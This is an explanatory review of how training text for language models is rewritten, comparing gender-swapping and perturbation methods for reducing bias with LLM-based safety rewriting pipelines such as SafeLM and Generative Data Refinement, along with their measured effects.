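# What rewriting training data to remove bias teaches about rewriting it for safety

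## Why training text is rewritten, for bias and for safety

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. The web contains prejudice, insults and instructions for committing crimes, and a model that learns from all of it picks these up too. Since about 2018, researchers have edited text before training to reduce social bias, for example by swapping "he" and "she" throughout a collection. Since 2025, some have also done this for safety, using one language model to rewrite harmful web pages and then training another on the result.

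Rewriting training text to remove bias and rewriting it for safety both rely on the assumption that changing the text will change the model predictably. How far this is true depends on what a model learns from text.

### How a model learns from text

A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge amount of text. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next more probable. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, write the quantity that training minimizes as the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). With natural logarithms, if the text continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", this quantity is about 0.7 for that token when the model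 gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 when the model gives it 0.01. Minimizing it makes whatever continuation the text contains more probable, even if that continuation is cruel or false.

A language model can predict the next word partly from which words have appeared together before, which researchers call co-occurrence. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) measured how much co-occurrence explains the way models learn facts. They identified facts that two open models had each learned during a short stretch of training, then repeated that stretch with some documents replaced. Without the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", the models learned fewer of those facts but still beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer by 31 to 67 percentage points. Learning stopped only when the researchers replaced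 every document that mentioned either half, which in one case meant 44% of the text.

They ran a similar experiment on gender, changing the pronouns in documents that mentioned a stereotyped profession to the less expected gender. Afterwards, the models showed a smaller gap between test sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that went against it. Co-occurrence is therefore one cause of both knowledge and bias, but it leaves much unexplained. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), a study of speech translation, the training text leaned heavily masculine, yet the models did not simply give each term the gender it most often had in that text. Someone who edits a corpus by counting word pairs therefore can't fully predict what the model will learn.

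Developers train models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the first stage, pretraining, as weeks or months of exposure to billions or trillions of examples, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as polite refusals or medical images. Some fine-tuning has nothing to do with safety, such as training a chatbot on school mathematics to improve its arithmetic. Researchers call this benign fine-tuning.

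Pretraining uses far more data than safety training, and Ji and colleagues argue that this makes whatever a model learns second easy to undo. They compare the model to a chain of springs, one for each dataset, with larger datasets as stiffer springs. Pulling the chain puts the same force on every spring, so the weakest stretches most. In symbols, F ∝ |D| · ΔD_KL, where F is the force, |D| is the size of a dataset and ΔD_KL is the change in the distance between the model's output and that dataset. If the pretraining corpus is 10,000 times the size of the safety dataset, later fine-tuning should disturb the safety behaviour roughly 10,000 times as much as the behaviour learned in pretraining.

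Their derivation pools all the datasets, so it leaves out the order in which the model was trained on them. But earlier training can still affect a model after its behaviour has been reversed. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), reverse training returned models' fine-tuned behaviour fully to its starting score, yet these models still gave the earlier fine-tuning text a higher probability than the original base model did. A pull toward pretraining cannot explain this on its own.

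The spring argument favours working on the pretraining text. Some evidence from bias research favours working on the fine-tuning data instead. *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* (2024), which fine-tunes models on gender-inclusive language, cites a 2022 finding by Steed and colleagues that bias in fine-tuning data affects a model's later behaviour more than bias in pretraining data does. Both positions could be right if recent training has the most influence on what a model does now and pretraining has the most influence on what it falls back to.

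### Social bias and harmful content

Social bias in a model is a systematic difference in how it treats or describes groups of people. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) limits the term to differences rooted in historical and structural inequalities of power. Even a sentence as mild as "Ask your secretary whether she can book the room" can contribute to it. Few readers would flag that sentence, and a single copy does no damage, but a corpus in which nearly every secretary is "she" can teach a model to assume that secretaries are women.

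One way to detect bias in a model is to compare the probabilities it gives to words that follow "The man was known for" and "The woman was known for". By one standard that Gallegos and colleagues list, every neutral word should be equally likely after both. By another, the probabilities should match those in a reference collection of text. These standards conflict whenever the reference text itself links some neutral words more with one gender, so a developer has to choose between them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a complaint from earlier surveys that many studies of bias never tie their work to an established definition. It also distinguishes demeaning or stereotyped descriptions from the unequal distribution of money and opportunities, as when software that sorts job applications favours men, and from services that work worse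 for some groups.

Here, harmful content means text that gives dangerous help or models abusive behaviour, such as "If she tries to leave, tell her you'll send the photos to her boss." But a charity's advice page might quote the same sentence as a warning. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) therefore separate "toxic" pages, which promote or instruct harm, from "topical" pages, which discuss it. They estimate that toxic pages make up 2.1 to 4.1% of the big web collections and topical pages 3.4 to 10.6%, so a crude filter that removed both would delete more legitimate discussion than harmful text.

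Toxic pages are hard to tell apart from other pages, even with good tools. On 491 pages experts had labelled by hand, the best classifier that Mendu and colleagues built around a GPT-4 model detected 79% of the toxic ones, compared with 51% for Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool. News reports that repeat hateful statements without endorsing them caused much of the difficulty.

Bias and safety problems in training text overlap. Hate speech belongs to both, and *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that deleting toxic sentences from a small corpus also lowered measured bias. But a harmful page is usually objectionable on its own when read in context, while bias can build up from many sentences that are individually fine.

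### Four things to do with a problem document

A developer can keep the document, remove it, label it or rewrite it.

There is a serious case for keeping toxic text in training data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compared a model pretrained on clean text with one whose pretraining text was 10% toxic. Without further treatment, the second model was more toxic, scoring 49.5 on one measure against 41.4 for the clean model. With a corrective prompt, its score fell to 29.1, and it responded better than the clean model to prompting and to direct steering of its internal activity. Perhaps a model has to learn what abuse looks like before anyone can steer it away from abuse. But the benefit depends entirely on the corrective step, which a person who downloads the model can leave out.

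Filtering, which removes flagged documents, avoids this dependence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, presents the view that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities that stay in place. Filtering is meant to stop such capabilities from forming. In the review's main example, O'Brien and colleagues filtered material on biological threats out of the pretraining data. Their models, with 6.9 billion weights, then withstood 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens of such material.

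Other results are less encouraging. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained several smaller models, adding rewritten harmful text and examples of refusal from the start of pretraining, partway through or never. Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) likewise warns that simple filtering can impoverish a model and leave it unable to handle unsafe requests.

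These findings probably differ because the tasks do. A model can't help with a biological weapon if it never learned the specialised knowledge required, whereas it needs some understanding of what stalking is to decline to help a stalker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. Filtering can also be unfair, because filters that delete every document containing a blocklisted word remove a disproportionate amount of text by minority writers, as Gallegos and colleagues note.

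Labelling adds a marker to a document without changing its text. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from machine translation, where "I'm happy" becomes "MALE I'm happy" so that the system can choose the correct French adjective. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scatters a marker for potentially unsafe content through harmful pages. When the finished model writes, a search program drops any draft if the model assigns a high probability to the marker coming next. The full benefit again requires someone to run the search program.

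The remaining option is safety rewriting, in which a language model (the rewriter) reworks harmful training text to keep the useful content and remove the harmful content or framing. The aim is to build safety into the model trained on that text. Maini and colleagues, who trained a model called SafeLM partly on such text, give the example of a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. A filter might delete the page, including the history it records. Their rewriter turned it into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the postcard shows and why the lynchings happened.

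### Three kinds of rewriting

Researchers use "rewriting" for edits that have little in common. The invented sentence "The nurse knew her place and did not question the dose" both stereotypes women and sets a bad example of how to behave on a hospital ward.

Swapping group terms changes "The nurse knew her place and did not question the dose" to "The nurse knew his place and did not question the dose." A program with a list of word pairs can do this to millions of sentences. Adding the swapped copies to the originals is called counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). "Nurse" then appears with "his" as often as with "her", but CDA has duplicated the bad example of a nurse who does not question the dose. The two versions also aren't quite equivalent, because "knew her place" has a history that "knew his place" lacks. Gallegos and colleagues raise this as a general objection to word lists, whose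 pairs often differ in meaning or connotation.

Neutralising the wording gives something like "The nurse gave the dose without questioning it." The editor removes the slant and otherwise keeps the meaning as close as possible. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected about 180,000 before-and-after pairs from Wikipedia, where volunteers routinely make such edits. In one, "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity" becomes a sentence about "lead programmers" and "their careers". Most of the pairs concern other loaded words, such as "pilfered from", which was changed to "based on". In a sample of 500, only about 12% involved assumptions about gender, race or another demographic category. Pryzant and colleagues wanted cleaner text for human readers, but researchers apply the same idea to training data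 when they replace "fireman" with "fire fighter", or "he" with a singular "they". In the nurse example, the edited sentence no longer has the gender or the sneer, and it still contains no judgment about whether the nurse should have spoken up.

Reframing with added context might produce this: "The nurse knew her place and did not question the dose, and the patient died of an error she had noticed; staff who suspect a mistake should always say so." Safety researchers call this recontextualisation. It is the only one of the three edits that addresses the bad example. It requires judgement, so developers use a language model for it instead of a word list. It also adds material that the original did not contain, in this case a death. The new version still pairs "nurse" with "her", so the stereotype is unchanged.

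### What debiasing might predict

Bias researchers have had years to find out how their edits go wrong, and by 2023 there was enough follow-up work for Gallegos and colleagues to survey the weaknesses of each method. Safety rewriting has no comparable record. Maini and colleagues published their work in 2025. An early follow-up, the timing study by Sam and colleagues, shares five members with that team and uses the same rewritten datasets. Rather than wait for more studies, developers who want to know the risks now could ask which known failures of debiasing to expect in safety rewriting.

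There is reason to expect some of the failures of rewriting for bias to recur in rewriting for safety, because in both cases the model learns whatever patterns remain in the edited text. But swapping pronouns is a much smaller change than writing a new page, and a habit of associating nurses with women may not respond to rewriting in the same way as a willingness to help a blackmailer. Whether a failure is likely to recur therefore has to be considered separately for each one.

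Rewriting training text can cause or leave four problems. An association can survive the edit because unchanged words still point to it, as a first name points to gender. Information can be lost or distorted in the rewrite. The rewriter can add its own style, opinions or errors, which the next model then learns. Behaviour that the edited text had suppressed can also return after further training, even on harmless material such as school mathematics.

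## How swapping group terms works and what it achieves

Swapping group terms reduces measured bias by evening out how often each group's terms appear in a given context. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the technique as counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), and a team led by Jieyu Zhao independently arrived at nearly the same technique that year.

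### From word list to augmented corpus

The program starts with a list of word pairs such as he–she, father–mother and actor–actress. Lu and colleagues picked theirs by hand, including some pairs that look odd, such as "tutors" with "governesses" and "governor" with "matron". The program replaces every listed word in the text with its partner. For example, "The nurse said she had phoned her husband, and the doctor thanked her" becomes "The nurse said he had phoned his wife, and the doctor thanked him."

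Swapping gendered words requires some grammatical information. "Her" becomes "his" before a noun but "him" as an object, so the program needs part-of-speech tags, which give each word's grammatical role. Lu and colleagues also made an exception for named people, because swapping "Queen Elizabeth" would produce "King Elizabeth". Their program leaves a gendered word alone if it refers to the same person as a proper noun. This rule requires data on coreference, meaning which words in a passage refer to the same person. Lu and colleagues' main dataset included this data, but for ordinary web text another program has to predict it.

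The program then adds the swapped copy to the corpus and keeps the original. If D is a set of texts x with labels y, and c is the swap, the new dataset is D ∪ {(c(x), y)}. The label y stays the same because the right answer should not depend on gender. For example, if the original is labeled to show that "the nurse" and "she" are the same person, the copy is labeled to show that "the nurse" and "he" are. Text for training a language model has no such labels, so the program adds only the swapped text.

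Suppose, with invented numbers, that "nurse" occurs in 100 sentences, 80 of them with "she" and 20 with "he".

| | "nurse" with "she" | "nurse" with "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 80 | 20 |
| Swapped copies | 20 | 80 |
| Augmented corpus | 100 | 100 |

A model that predicted the pronoun only from these counts would give "she" four times the probability of "he" before augmentation, and would give the two equal probabilities afterwards. The same holds for any word w that is not on the list: if w originally occurs N(w, she) times with "she" and N(w, he) times with "he", then after augmentation it occurs N(w, she) + N(w, he) times with each pronoun.

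Swapping does not change associations between two words that are not on the list. If 40 of the 100 nurse sentences contain "caring", then 80 of the 200 sentences in the augmented corpus do, which is the same proportion. Lu and colleagues' list also omits first names and words such as "ponytail" that are only indirectly associated with gender.

### What happened to the models

To test whether models change along with the counts, Lu and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in gender, such as "The doctor ran because he was late" and the same sentence with "she". They then compared the scores that a model gave the two sentences. The bias for one occupation is the average difference in score, s(a) − s(b), over its pairs (a, b). They averaged the absolute values of these biases over all occupations, so that a leaning toward male engineers would not cancel out a leaning toward female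 nurses.

CDA cut bias by about two thirds in two coreference systems, which decide whether, for instance, "the doctor" and "he" are the same person. Bias fell from 3.00 to 1.03 in one and from 2.95 to 0.93 in the other, while accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. In a language model, bias was measured as the gap between an occupation's log-probability after "He is a" and after "She is a". CDA reduced it by 46%, from 0.054 to 0.029, which means the typical gap between the two probabilities shrank from about 5.5% to about 3%. That bias was small to begin with, and the model was a small recurrent network (an older design than the one behind today's chatbots) trained on fewer than 37,000 sentences.

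A cruder swap, without the exceptions for grammar and named people, cut the language model's bias by 85%. That result is somewhat less impressive than it sounds because Lu and colleagues also made their test sentences with the cruder swap, so the test measures exactly the change that the swap trains into the model.

The change in bias during training is better evidence that CDA is useful. When the models trained on the original text, their bias grew as their predictions improved, which we would expect if the stereotypes in a corpus help to predict its words. Bias grew much less when they trained on the augmented text.

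CDA can also overshoot when combined with other treatments. Lu and colleagues combined it with a method that removes gender from a model's numerical representations of words, which they applied before and after training. One coreference system, which had favoured men by 2.74 on average, then favoured women by 2.89.

### Names and duplicated text

The exception for named people leaves some of the imbalance in place. Suppose 30 of the 80 "she" sentences about nurses concern a named woman, and 5 of the 20 "he" sentences concern a named man. If the program copies these 35 sentences without swapping them, the augmented corpus has "nurse" 125 times with "she" and 75 times with "he", instead of 100 times with each. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) warned in *It's All in the Name* that this could even reinforce a stereotype, because a sentence about Tom, a powerful executive, and what "he"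 did would now appear twice.

They solved the problem by swapping first names too. They took the 2,500 most common names of each gender from US Social Security records, which show how many boys and girls received each name, and matched each male name with a female one. Paired names had to be similarly common and similarly specific to one gender. Pairing "Taylor", a name for both men and women, with "John" would sometimes replace one man's name with another's. Pairing the very common "James" with the rare "Sybil" would make "Sybil" appear mostly in sentences originally about men, so the name would become a new sign of a male context. Some names, such as "Rose" and "Mark", are also ordinary words, so the program uses name-recognition software to tell the two uses apart.

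Hall Maudslay and colleagues also disliked the duplication in CDA because it produces a corpus in which almost every word occurs an even number of times and the vocabulary is too small for the length of the text. Their alternative, counterfactual data substitution (CDS), gives each document a 50% chance of having its terms swapped in place. It adds no text, so the 100 nurse sentences stay 100. If each is in a different document, about 50 will have "she" afterwards, usually between 40 and 60. Deciding once per document makes the balance rougher when many of the sentences come from a few documents, but it keeps each person's gender consistent throughout a document.

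To test these changes, they trained word vectors, lists of numbers that represent each word based on the words that appear near it. Full language models were already replacing word vectors in 2019, but the vectors made it possible to look for bias that remained among words not on the list, such as a link between "football" and "business" that exists because both occur in text about men.

They first found the 500 words that leaned most strongly male and the 500 that leaned most strongly female in vectors trained on untreated text. They then had a program group the same words by the similarity of their vectors after treatment, and measured how closely the groups matched the original male–female division. This measure, cluster purity, is 1 if the groups reproduce the division perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. With CDS and name pairing, it fell by 58% on a corpus of news text, to 0.42,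 and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.61, an average fall of 49%.

Both versions with name pairing did significantly better on this measure than all the other treatments. Even with name pairing, a classifier could still identify the original gender leaning of 88.9% of the Wikipedia words tested.

Swapping also preserved knowledge about gender that a model should have. On analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", word vectors from untreated news text gave the wrong answer 9.3% of the time. Swapping terms in the text lowered this error rate, while the main rival method, which removes gender from the vectors mathematically, raised it to at least 27.1%. A model trained on swapped text still has plenty of evidence that nieces are female, because the program swaps "niece" and "she" together.

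Name pairing has continued to work on newer models. In *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) built a coreference test from passages of fiction and used it on models related to BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Swapping names reduced gender bias more than replacing them with anonymous placeholders did.

### Languages with grammatical gender

Replacing one word at a time works well enough in English because few English words mark gender. In the Spanish phrase "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer), all three words mark gender, so changing only the noun gives the ungrammatical "el ingeniera experto". *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that changes the whole phrase to "la ingeniera experta".

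The program analyses the grammar of the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must now change, and puts those into the right form. The third step is the hard part. For every pair of grammatically linked words, such as a noun and its adjective, the program scores how well their genders agree. It multiplies these scores together, along with a factor for each word that favours leaving it unchanged, and chooses the combination of genders with the highest product.

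Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages. In the original Spanish model, "el ingeniero bueno" (the good male engineer) was about 41 times as probable at the start of a sentence as "la ingeniera buena" (the good female engineer). Their method reduced this to about 7 times. Across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, stereotyping fell by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

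Simple swapping, by contrast, made the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" about 170 times as probable in the Spanish model, and more probable than either correct phrase. So a model learns the mistakes in an edit as readily as the balance the edit was meant to create. The more careful method also makes mistakes. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), it may change the gender of "ingeniero" but not "escritor", because it can't detect that both nouns refer to the same person.

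### Letting a language model make the swap

Word lists can also produce errors in English. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (Tokpo and Calders, 2023) applied Hall Maudslay and colleagues' list to a set of online biographies. One biography, of a woman with two accountancy degrees, then read "received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy", because the list had pairs for "bachelor" and "master". It had no pair for "himself" and "herself", so other biographies had a man teaching "herself" to program.

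Tokpo and Calders trained a language model to write the counterfactuals instead. They had no large collection of correct examples to train it on, so they made one by repairing the output of the word list. One existing model flagged words that looked out of place, another replaced them, and a classifier removed sentences whose apparent gender had not changed. Their model then learned to turn the original sentences into the repaired ones, with a penalty whenever its output kept the original gender.

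The new sentences read better, but they did not consistently reduce bias more than the word list did. In one test, a classifier predicted from a biography whether a person's job was one that mostly men or mostly women do, and Tokpo and Calders compared how often it was right for each gender. The gap in true positive rates fell from 0.105 to 0.043 with the model's counterfactuals and to 0.045 with the word list, a negligible difference. When the task was to label online comments as toxic or not, the word list did better, with a gap of 0.021 against 0.039. Both were far below the starting gap of 0.940, which was so large because the researchers had deliberately skewed the data. Most of the benefit seems to come from balancing the counts, which even a clumsy swap achieves.

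*FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) also automates compiling the word list from which the repairs start. Given only the pair "she" and "he", its program finds other gendered words in a corpus and generates a partner for each.

Race and age are harder to swap than gender, because "black" and "white" are often colours and a person's age may appear as a number. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, paid 524 people to rewrite short passages so that someone in them had a different gender, race or age, and collected 98,583 rewrites. They trained a model, the perturber, on these rewrites. It takes a passage, a word in it and a new group, and changes the word along with whatever else has to change. Given a passage about Queen Victoria, the word "her" and the group "man", it rewrote the whole passage to be about King Victor.

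They ran the perturber over the whole training corpus of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, replacing the original text rather than adding to it, and trained a new model on the result. They also did this with a corpus a tenth of the size. The new models, called FairBERTa, had an average accuracy within 0.4 points of RoBERTa's on six language tasks.

The clearest gains in fairness were for gender. One benchmark puts different descriptions of people into otherwise identical sentences and measures how often a model treats two descriptions significantly differently. For descriptions related to gender, this fell from 36.1% to 19.9% with the smaller corpus and from 40.6% to 35.7% with the full one. Results for age and race were less consistent. The CrowS-Pairs benchmark measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped one, and the ideal score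 is 50%. The score for age rose from 50.6% to 63.2% with the smaller corpus, and the score for race rose from 53.9% to 57.6% with the full one. Qian and colleagues suspect that age is difficult because people express it in so many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago".

They also compared perturbing the pretraining text with perturbing the fine-tuning data, measuring how often a model's answers changed when the perturber altered the people in a question. With ordinary fine-tuning, 4.66% of RoBERTa's answers changed. Perturbing only the pretraining text reduced this to 3.57%, perturbing only the fine-tuning data to 3.23%, and perturbing both to 3.19%. Perturbing the fine-tuning data was thus more effective, and perturbing the pretraining text as well added almost nothing. But the perturber produced both the training text and the test, so these figures may overstate the method's benefit,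 as the figures for the crude swap did in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

A more recent variant aims to limit damage to a model's general language ability. In February 2026, Parihar, Parde and colleagues argued in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* that swapped sentences are often too unlike the text a model learned from. They use a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to rephrase each swapped sentence with more context. They then discard the 30% of the results that the model being debiased is least certain how to interpret, and fine-tune it on the rest.

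Ordinary CDA lowered the share of test items on which BERT ranked a meaningful continuation above a meaningless one from 79.87% to 68.41%. CDA with the added context lowered it only to 78.67%. It also reduced bias slightly more than ordinary CDA did. BERT's score on CrowS-Pairs fell from 58.01% to 54.96% with ordinary CDA and to 53.43% with context.

An 11-point loss from ordinary CDA is much worse than anything Lu and colleagues or Qian and colleagues reported. Some of the loss might come from training so long on one kind of text rather than from the swaps, since Parihar and colleagues fine-tuned their models for dozens of passes over a collection of news commentary. They did not include a model fine-tuned on the same commentary without swaps for comparison.

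### A controlled test in 2026

CDA makes a corpus longer and more repetitive as well as more balanced, so a fall in bias after CDA may not be due to the swap. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* separates these effects. The researchers trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words, including speech to children, books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Terms for men appeared twice as often in this corpus as terms for women. The researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term, which enlarged the corpus by about 59%. For comparison, they made another corpus by duplicating the same number of randomly chosen sentences.

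The model trained on the CDA corpus learned some aspects of language more slowly, though it nearly caught up by the end, and its bias stayed clearly below that of a model trained on the original text. Random duplication held performance back just as much but reduced bias only a little, so most of the reduction in bias came from the swap, and the slower learning came from the repetition. Learning may have been slower partly because every model trained for the same 140,000 steps, which allowed 20 passes through the original corpus but only about 13 through the enlarged one. Repeating the CDA run with different random starting points barely changed the results.

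They also applied Qian and colleagues' perturber to the corpus, but only for gender and race, because changing age produced too many errors. It altered 84.9% of the passages, nearly always for gender. Bias fell further than with CDA, and performance improved slightly. The researchers suggest that the perturber introduces more varied wording and covers more groups. It also replaces text instead of adding to it, which would explain why learning did not slow down.

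These models are small, and unlike chatbots they are masked models, which learn to fill in hidden words. The bias score is the average of two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which both test for a preference for stereotyped wording. Neither measures how a model would treat people in a real application. The researchers recommend using such models to find promising methods, because they need about 30 hours of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT. They say that anything promising then needs confirmation on larger models. Qian and colleagues had already supplied some of that evidence for perturbation, using a corpus of 160 gigabytes. For CDA, the random-duplication control answers an objection that Lu and colleagues' experiments had not ruled out, that enlarging the corpus in any way might have reduced bias as much.

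## How harmful pretraining text is rewritten and what it achieves

Safety researchers ask a language model to rewrite harmful web pages and tell it what to keep, because a word list can't make such pages harmless. Of three published pipelines that do this, one turns suspect pages into lessons for children, another tries to change as little as possible, and the third controls the model's choice of each word.

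### Grading and rewriting web pages

The pipeline that Maini and colleagues built for SafeLM first gives every page a safety score from 0 to 5. The score is based on the worst content on the page and determines how the pipeline handles that page.

| Score | What earns it, for example | What the pipeline does with the page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Keeps it |
| 1 | Mild swearing, a passing mention of alcohol | Rewrites it |
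| 2 | A minor insult, medical advice without a disclaimer | Rewrites it |
| 3 | A stereotype, moderate violence, a brief mention of self-harm | Rewrites it |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, encouragement of self-harm | Makes a refusal and a moral lesson from it |
| 5 | Violent threats, instructions for illegal acts | Makes a refusal and a moral lesson from it |

Many of the pages the pipeline rewrites are therefore not very harmful. A page can qualify because it contains the word "damn". Stereotypes score 3, so the pipeline also rewrites some of the text that worries bias researchers.

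GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, produced reference scores for a sample of pages. Two cheaper classifiers then scored the corpus, and each page received the higher of their two scores. Maini and colleagues preferred false alarms to missed harm, and some false alarms did occur. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they tried as a scorer, gave a 4 to a cheerful article about motorised sunglasses because it supposedly suggested self-harm.

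The rewriter was Llama-3.1-8B. It was first instructed to write a summary that avoided explicit details, but the results left out important parts of the original. It did better when instructed to write a script that a teacher could read aloud to children, keeping every idea but explaining why the sensitive ones are sensitive. The final instructions use a format picked at random from a dozen, including a podcast, a textbook chapter and a conversation between parent and child, which was the format used for the lynching postcard. Every sentence also has to be safe when read on its own. The rewritten pages total about 100 billion tokens.

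For pages that score 4 or 5, the rewriter instead invents a dialogue in which one person asks for something harmful that the page contains, and the other politely declines, explains why and perhaps suggests an alternative. The program replaces the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations, so that the training data includes many kinds of people refusing. Llama is then instructed to turn each dialogue into an article that focuses on the ethical principle involved instead of the particular request. These articles are the "moral education" data. Each is two steps removed from the original page, so little of the page's information is likely to survive.

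Finally, the pipeline inserts the marker for unsafe content at a random 5% of the positions in a harmful page. At each step of writing, a search program called SafeBeam discards the half of the possible continuations that are most likely to be followed by the marker.

### How much of SafeLM's improvement came from rewriting

To find out what each step contributes, Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on successive versions of the corpus. They gave all the models the same kind of ordinary safety training, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which is benign but tends to weaken safety training. Then they measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests a model complies with. In their main result, which they repeat in the final conference version, the ASR fell from 38.8% to 8.4%.

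| Training text | ASR after benign fine-tuning | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only pages that score 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewritten pages (scores 1 to 3) | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Plus markers and SafeBeam | 8.4% | −11.6 |

Rewriting's share of the improvement depends on the baseline. Adding the rewritten pages to the safest text lowered the ASR by 10.2 points, which is 29% of the fall from 43.8% to 8.4%. But a developer who now trains on raw web text would start from 38.8%. For that developer, dropping the unsafe pages and adding rewritten versions of the milder ones would lower the ASR by 5.2 points, or 17% of the total improvement.

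Rewriting accounts for a much larger share of the improvement if it also includes the refusals and moral lessons that a language model made from harmful pages. Together, the three kinds of new text lowered the ASR by 18.8 points from the raw-text level, about 62% of the improvement. But a refusal, unlike a rephrased page, shows the model how to behave when someone asks for help, which is very close to what the test measures.

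SafeLM's 10.2-point gain comes from rewriting pages that ranged from slightly rude to moderately disturbing. The worst pages were never simply rephrased, so SafeLM doesn't show what would happen if a developer rewrote bomb-making instructions as a careful classroom lesson and trained a model on the result.

Maini and colleagues say that moral education brought the largest gain, but it reduced the attack success rate the least of the four ingredients. It did bring the rate to its lowest level before the markers were added. The order in which they added the ingredients may also matter, and they tried only one. If they had added the refusals first, some of the reduction now attributed to the rewritten pages might have been attributed to the refusals.

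In the BabyLM experiment with CDA, random duplication showed that a longer corpus did not explain most of the fall in bias. The SafeLM experiments have no similar control, such as a model trained on the safest pages plus 100 billion tokens of harmless text in the same classroom style, so some of the 10.2 points might come from the style or the extra text. General ability hardly changed, with average scores on nine standard tests of 42.8% for raw text, 43.5% with the rewritten pages, and 42.9% with the refusals and moral lessons as well.

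The markers brought the largest single reduction without removing any text. The pipeline inserts them into the original harmful text, so this step restores material that the earlier steps had replaced. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) criticise the random placement because a marker can appear before the harmful passage it should flag. The model then does not learn to judge what it has just written. They think this is why the markers are much less effective without SafeBeam.

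Sam and colleagues trained models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, then added rewritten text, refusals and markers. With ordinary sampling, the model that started on the new material at 20% was the safest after benign fine-tuning. With SafeBeam, starting immediately worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the marker means. Starting later also meant seeing less of the new material, so the experiment varied both timing and amount. Still, with ordinary sampling, the model that started at 20% was safer than the one that saw the most new material, so more rewritten text isn't always better.

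All these models are small. For comparison, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 501 billion weights, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The safety measures it lists for the pretraining text include removing duplicates and using automated filters to detect, remove or redact unwanted content, but not rewriting pages to make them safer.

### Changing as little as possible

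The SafeLM rewriter has a lot of freedom and can, for example, invent a parent and child who discuss a postcard. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, sets stricter limits on rewriting. The goal is to rescue text that developers now throw away because it contains private information or abuse, while keeping the text close to what people wrote.

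They state the goal formally. Let x be an original text and y its rewritten version. Let h be a test that gives 1 if a text meets some criterion, such as containing no insults, and 0 if it does not. Let Δ(x, y) be a measure of how far apart the two texts are. The rewriter g should then produce, for every x in the dataset,

y ~ g(· | x) with h(y) = 1 and Δ(x, y) as small as possible.

The invented post "That idiot of a mayor put the bus fare up to $3" could be rewritten as "The mayor put the bus fare up to $3", which passes the test and stays close to the original. "Public transport matters to many people" also passes, but it is much further from the original and leaves out the fare increase. Judged by closeness to the original, the conversation about the postcard is a poor rewrite, even if it is a good lesson, because most of it is new.

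The definition does not settle the hard choices of what h tests for and how to measure Δ. Jiang and colleagues instruct a language model to remove the unwanted content and keep the rest, rather than calculating a minimum, and then check how well it did.

The test on abusive text used 100,000 post-and-reply pairs from a politics board on 4chan, a forum notorious for racism and obscenity. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote them. Their average toxicity score from Perspective API fell from 0.19 to 0.13, about the same as the 0.14 scored by conversations that the same model made up from scratch.

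The measure is not very demanding, however. One of the most abusive boards on the web averages only 0.19, so the average must be a poor guide to its worst posts. In Mendu and colleagues' test, Perspective API also missed about half of the toxic pages. These scores describe the text, not the behaviour of a model trained on it. Jiang and colleagues did fine-tune a model on the cleaned posts, but mainly to check whether it could still learn facts from them.

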